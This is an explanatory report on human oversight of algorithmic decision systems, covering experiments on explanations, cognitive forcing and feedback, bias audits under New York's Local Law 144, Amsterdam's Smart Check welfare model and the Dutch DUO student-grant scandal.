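Explanations can also make decisions fairer by one measure without helping people recognise mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI gave everyone the same recommendations and got six wrong, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

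*When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a test in which people reviewed an AI's recommendations. One group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", another saw highlighted words that predicted gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlighting. Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. But people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI more often than those who saw job-related words, by 4.5 percentage points. Their overrides went against the stereotype whether or not the AI was right, which narrowed the difference in error rates between men and women. Highlighting job-related words widened that difference because people accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations.

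The gap can narrow without any gain in accuracy. Suppose someone overrides two of the AI's six "teacher" recommendations for women, one wrong and one right. This corrects one error and adds another, so six of the 14 answers are still wrong. But the share of women professors mistaken for teachers falls from three in four to two in four, while the AI still classifies every man professor correctly.

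An employer might value the smaller gap, but it does not show that recruiters have learned to spot the software's mistakes. The benefit also depends on what the explanation highlights. The two systems here made identical recommendations, but people resisted the one that visibly used gender.

### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result. Their explanations showed how biased the AI was overall, which group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed. In the experiment, 48 members of the public without legal training decided whether to grant parole. They worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a fairness explanation, in varying order.

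For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, then averaged these differences across participants. The average difference was smallest with fairness explanations, but participants also made the most decisions in that condition. The last column shows the average difference expected if participants had decided each case by coin toss.

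| Condition | Decisions per person | Average racial difference in denials | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 19 points | 20 points |
| With AI and fairness explanation | 32 | 14 points | 14 points |

Someone who decides parole by coin toss for four Black and four white candidates will often deny it to three from one group and one or two from the other. With 16 candidates from each group, the shares denied parole will usually be closer. Because the measure does not record which group was denied more often, these chance differences do not cancel out across participants.

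Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. The close match with coin tosses still gives strong reason to doubt that the explanations reduced bias. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and participants found the system with fairness explanations harder to use. The recommendations and explanations were also simulated, so the experiment could not test whether people would use accurate information about a real system's bias.

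### Why explanations had different effects

The parole result may come from how the researchers measured bias, but that does not explain why the other two experiments differed. Seeing that an AI used gender made people in both experiments think the AI was less fair, but it led them to favour women more in the biography experiment and less in the loan experiment.

One possible reason is that the explanations in the loan experiment showed gender beside employment, loan size and other relevant features, whereas the gendered explanation in the biography experiment contained no good reason to believe the recommendation. Loan participants could disapprove of the use of gender and still find the other features convincing. To correct the bias, they had to work out whether the recommendation would have changed without gender, which is harder than noticing that gender was included.

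*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a finding from five studies with 731 people that explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A chart in a recruiter's scoring software may explain where a candidate's score came from, but the recruiter still has to read the CV to judge whether the score is right.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

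Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting recommendations by making people think first. For example, the software can delay its recommendation or require the reviewer to make an initial decision. A recruiter who has already judged an application can compare that judgment with the software's score.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. On average, the benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. In Green and Chen's experiment, making an initial estimate also nearly eliminated the racial difference in how strongly high risk scores influenced people.

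Other trials found no benefit. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had suggested forcing designs for psychiatry, where their effects were unknown. In a trial described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias they took from AI recommendations, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. In the heart-sound trial, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer did worse once the AI had become unreliable, because they abandoned their own correct answers.

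An initial judgment can protect a reviewer only if it is good enough and the reviewer is willing to keep it. This may explain some of the difference between the trials, though nobody has tested that directly. A recruiter who is prejudiced against group B will also bring that prejudice to a first judgment, made without a fair score that could reduce it.

People tend to dislike designs that force them to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduced overreliance often frustrated users the most. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort, but that people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand it. Recruiters' work is routine but has high stakes for applicants,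 so their response is hard to predict.

The extra step also takes time. If it added two minutes to each file, the recruiter in the hiring example would get through about 41 files a day instead of 50. But the employer would have a record of the recruiter's first judgments, which it could use to measure how often the software changed the recruiter's mind.

### Feedback, incentives and training

Reviewers could also learn from experience which recommendations to distrust. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) tested this using a task with a known right answer. For each of 16 pictures, participants had a minute to estimate the number of dots, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They earned more for accurate answers.

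The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and assumed the rest of the picture was similar. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were far too low. The researchers divided 1,263 people into four groups. One group got no help, one saw which areas the algorithm had counted, one learned the right answer after every picture, and one got both kinds of help.

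| Help | Followed the algorithm less? | More accurate than with no help? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | No, possibly less accurate |
| Right answer after each picture | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes, most of all | No significant difference |

The explanation seems to have helped people realise that the algorithm was wrong, but not find a better answer. Walter (2023) argues in *Human Oversight Done Right* that identifying poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. An earlier version of the dot study concluded that explanations made people less accurate, but its authors now treat that result more cautiously because it depended partly on implausibly low guesses.

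Feedback may have helped people by making them better at estimating dots, even if they learned nothing about when to trust the algorithm's advice. The pictures contained between 942 and 3,084 dots, so someone who had learned the answers to a few had a good starting point for the next.

The experiment's second part has a similar problem. Another 302 people got both kinds of help, but in every other picture the dots were spread evenly and the algorithm was accurate. Their final answers were closer to the algorithm's estimates for those pictures. Biermann and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that people relied on the advice more when it was good, but people who estimate well will also end up closer to accurate advice if they ignore it.

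Financial incentives can encourage people to challenge an AI, but people still miss many of its errors. Shimabukuro (2026), in a blog post written with help from an AI model, reports an experiment in which incentives raised how often people overrode faulty answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, people were 44 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

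There is less evidence that training helps reviewers resist biased advice. Taking an implicit association test may have changed which candidates people favoured, but it did not significantly change how strongly they followed the AI. Practice on cases with known answers looks more promising, and planted-error tests could provide it at work.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An employer could also focus human review on the cases where the software's predictions are least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to select these cases with a threshold. The system estimates the probability of an outcome, such as an applicant being qualified, and calculates the entropy of that estimate, the measure of uncertainty that Douer and Meyer also use. Entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 bits selects every applicant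 whose estimated chance of being qualified is between about 32% and 68%.

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle these cases. With selective abstention, the system withholds its prediction and the person decides without it. With selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. In both, a person also makes the decision when the system is confident.

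Either rule can affect one group more than another. A system often has less data about minority groups, so its predictions about them may be less certain. Suppose 100 of the 500 applicants from group A and 200 of the 500 from group B fall in the uncertain range. Under abstention, recruiters would decide on 20% of group A and 40% of group B without the software's help. If unaided decisions take longer or vary more between recruiters, group B would face more delay and inconsistency. If recruiters judge these cases better than the software, group B could benefit.

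Friction can create a gap even when a recruiter treats every flag alike. Suppose the software recommends half of the uncertain applicants, 50 from group A and 100 from group B. A cautious recruiter turns down 20% of these flagged recommendations and leaves every rejection unchanged. This removes 10 people from group A and 20 from group B, which widens the selection gap by 2 percentage points.

The threshold can also miss biased predictions, because software may be confident and wrong. Suppose it gives some applicants from B a 20% chance of being qualified, although 40% of them are. The entropy of that estimate is 0.72 bits, which is too low for the applicants to be flagged for closer review. With the correct estimate, the entropy would have been 0.97 bits and they would have been flagged. An employer therefore has to check that the software's probabilities are accurate within each group before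 relying on the threshold.

Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction is easier to justify than abstention because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps the prediction. They are less sure that friction leads to better decisions. The court in *Loomis* required five written warnings with COMPAS reports, and they doubt that these make judges more sceptical.

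Their paper analyses hypothetical cases and does not test either arrangement on reviewers. They support their doubts about lenders' overrides by citing Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail judges. Their legal argument for friction could be right even if recruiters routinely ignore the flag.

### Time, authority and the design of the work

Better information may not help much if reviewers have no time to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* asked four small groups from psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

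The reviewers preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other reviewers. The researchers used these preferences and psychological research on job satisfaction to develop twelve design considerations. They did not test whether the resulting designs would help people catch more errors.

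For a recruiter, such a design might group similar applications and provide a way to discuss suspicious patterns with colleagues. That could make some biases easier to notice, but the recruiter would still need permission to act on them. Recruiters would also have a reason to avoid these discussions if their employer judged them by the number of files they finish.

The evidence on giving reviewers more time or authority is mixed. In the pathology experiment, a countdown did not increase how often the AI misled people, but it made the resulting errors larger. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, while most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers in a workplace to different caseloads or override powers.

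### Laboratory and field evidence

The evidence described here for explanations, bias disclosures, cognitive forcing, feedback and incentives comes from laboratory and online experiments. Selective referral has mostly theoretical support, and the oversight interfaces come from workshops. The best field evidence is on the simpler change of showing or withholding a recommendation. In randomised trials, seeing a risk score did not make Wisconsin judges more accurate, but child protection workers who saw one prevented more injuries. The Allegheny County study also took place in the field, but it did not test the effects of the workers' information and authority separately.

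An employer could run its own trial by randomly assigning some recruiters to judge files before seeing the score. Suppose recruiters currently catch 40% of planted errors and the employer hopes to raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the employer would need about 97 planted errors in each group. Ten recruiters who each review ten planted errors a month could cover both groups in about two months, though differences between recruiters would make the trial take longer. The employer would also have to plant some correct rejections.

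## Monitoring many decisions at once

The recruiter in the hiring example would need to tally recommendations for about 15 working days to detect the system's 10-point selection gap. The employer could have software keep the same tally. This is group-level monitoring, which means checking statistics over many decisions for differences between groups. It can reveal a bias that nobody could find in a single file, and it can help show whether the bias comes from the software or the recruiter.

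### Who creates the gap

The employer has to record each applicant's group, the system's recommendation, the recruiter's decision and, where possible, how well the applicant later did the job. With only the final decisions, it could not tell the following three cases apart. In each, 50% of group A and 40% of group B get an interview.

| What the recruiter does | System recommends (A, B) | Recruiter invites (A, B) | Gap before review | Gap after review |
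|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 250, 200 | 250, 200 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Turns down 50 people from B | 250, 250 | 250, 200 | 0 points | 10 points |
| Corrects part of the system's bias | 260, 180 | 250, 200 | 16 points | 10 points |

In the first case, the employer should start with the software. In the second, better software would not help, because the recruiter creates the whole gap. In the third, the recruiter narrows the gap, so an employer who abolished human review because of the final figures would widen it to 16 points.

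The records cannot show what the recruiter would have decided without the software, so someone who confirms everything might produce a similar gap with a fairer system.

The employer could learn how rejected applicants would have done by interviewing 30 from each group, chosen at random, every month. After three months, it would expect to find about 9 qualified people among the 90 from group A and about 21 among the 90 from group B. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

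### Investigating a gap and acting on it

As in Kentucky's courts, a gap can appear even if nobody treats the groups differently. Suppose the employer has two vacancies and invites 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of group. If 375 people from A apply for the first vacancy and 125 for the second, while B's applicants split evenly, the employer will invite 50% of A and 40% of B. Comparing the groups within each vacancy would show no gap.

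If the gap remains, the employer should look for a relevant difference, such as a licence that fewer people in B hold, and ask whether the job requires it. EU law, like Britain's Equality Act, can accept a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group. The rule must be an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate and does not by itself prove discrimination.

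The employer can then remove a proxy, retrain the software, give recruiters new instructions or stop using the system. The employer would be wise to decide beforehand how large a gap would lead to each step, because a manager who has already paid for the software can easily explain a gap away.

### Three layers of oversight

A recruiter who reviews 50 files a day is poorly placed to monitor many decisions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people monitor results over days or weeks and can retrain the system or change the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. People in each layer repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass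 a problem to another layer.

One example is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets a warning about a bad recording and can ignore the score. A technician watches how scores shift between groups and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness issue and can also stop the software.

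The people at each layer need information from the others. The hiring manager may notice three garbled transcripts without realising that non-native speakers are losing points as a group, while the technician may see that pattern without knowing about the transcripts.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding such a flaw on paper is useful, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use the template cause less harm.

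### Overseers who may also fail

The people in all three layers can be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues that organisations should assume this from the start. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and limited terms of office are designed on the assumption that officials may fail, which is part of why citizens can reasonably trust them.

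Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision as it is made, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, who can only correct it afterwards. He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

- **Justification:** an organisation should show that its overseers are competent, preferably with tests.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract.
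- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, as on a jury, in case one of them has bad motives.
- **Limited competence:** no single institution should hold all the power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people should be able to challenge decisions, and overseers should answer for theirs.
- **Transparency:** outsiders should be able to see how the oversight works.

The principles can conflict. Laux acknowledges that rotating auditors may prevent them from gaining experience with a system. When overseers decide together, each may rely on the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case. Laux supports Green's proposal to test oversight before using a system, but points out that this requires agreement on what a fair result is. Laux's proposal as a whole is theoretical, though New York's experience supports its premise.

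### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the hiring example, the ratio for group B is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so recommending one fewer person from B would put the system below the threshold. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio.

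In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many of the other companies may not have broken any rule. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Wright and colleagues found in *Null Compliance* (2024) that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

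Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

The real differences could be larger or smaller, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people applied in the hiring example without stating their group. If all of them belonged to B and the system rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 200 / 600, or 33%. If it recommended them all, the rate would be 300 / 600, or 50%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the less extreme assumption that the applicants of unknown group had the same mix of groups as the rest.

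Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, even when it has enough people to reveal a large gap. Suppose 19 of every 1,000 monthly applicants belong to such a group. One month's figures would be almost useless, since chance would typically move a 40% selection rate by about 11 points. After a year, the group would have 228 applicants and the typical error would be about 3 points, small enough to notice a 10-point gap. The auditor could still leave the group out because its share of applicants would still be below 2%.

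Other rules make the audits even less informative about a particular employer:

- Auditors can pool data from several employers and jobs, so an employer may publish an audit that contains none of its own decisions.
- If there is too little real data, they can use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator.
- For tools that score people, they report how many in each group scored above the median. An employer that invites only the top 10% learns little from this about its own decisions.
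- They measure the tool's output and not the final decision, so they would miss a recruiter who turned down 50 people from B.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the DCWP's work. DLA Piper reports that the DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The review is an example of institutionalised distrust, since a second overseer found that the first was missing most of the potential problems, but it took more than two years.

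### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam monitored its system much more thoroughly. City staff selected welfare applications for investigation by hand, and the city wanted a model called Smart Check to do this instead. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses what happened, using totals that the city calculated because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records.

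The model used 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnicity. The city first ran it on past applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This table shows the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
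| Wrong flags among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that staff had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, but on another measure, the difference between parents and other applicants grew.

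The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because staff had marked over half of the training cases as worth investigating, compared with about 7% of welfare recipients in practice. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed because the pilot was short.

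The project failed to produce a fair model, but the monitoring worked. The city found the first bias before it could hurt anyone. It found the second within months, but by then investigators had wrongly asked people for bank statements or visited them at home. The city's earlier tests had shown that the manual process was biased too, with women more likely than men to face a wrongful investigation. But the model replaced that process completely during the pilot, so nobody could say which was fairer. The city could have compared the two by leaving a random share of applications to its staff.

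### Bias in data that nobody collected

Amsterdam could check for bias because it knew applicants' nationalities, but the Dutch education agency DUO did not record students' migration background. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple formula to score students' risk of wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher scores. Holstege and colleagues report that the formula disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, and that this went unnoticed for over ten years while DUO scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024, the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

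*DUO CUB*, a summary of an investigation by the foundation Algorithm Audit, concludes that the risk formula was biased and that the staff who chose which students to check reinforced the bias. According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), staff were less suspicious of students who lived in student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live.

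Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators had to rely on surnames and estimates until the national statistics office provided figures, which suggested that the bias was stronger than the government had thought. The GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allows an exception where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how the two laws fit together.

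They tested a method that does not need such data. Their software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk classifications vary most. It then checks the results on students it had set aside, using a stricter standard of evidence because it makes many comparisons. DUO flagged students most often in a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents.

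This result is less impressive than it sounds because DUO's formula gave exactly those students higher scores. To recognise discrimination, someone also had to know that students with a non-European background were overrepresented in that group. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the method as a starting point for human experts. In 2026, a Dutch state commission recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

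### What complaints and individual review can find

Lawyers noticed the pattern at DUO before it appeared in official statistics. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) describes a survey in which 32 lawyers reported on 376 court cases over the grant and said the student had a migration background in 367 of them. The survey gave investigators good reason to look for bias but could not measure it, because students who go to court are not a random sample and 38 of the 70 lawyers approached did not share information.

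Court cases also showed that DUO sometimes relied on questionable surveys of a student's neighbours, and it lost one case in four. If DUO had investigated every group equally often on such evidence, a comparison of groups would have looked fair even though students still had to repay money they were entitled to.

Complaints can also miss discrimination because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, opaque systems make it difficult for people to tell whether they have suffered it. The people affected can be more useful if an organisation consults them early. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

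Complaints and statistics are most useful together. Suppose an applicant complains that the hiring software ignored a foreign licence. The recruiter can correct that decision, and the employer can then search its records for other applicants with foreign licences and count how many the software rejected. Before the complaint, the employer would not have thought to monitor these applicants as a group.
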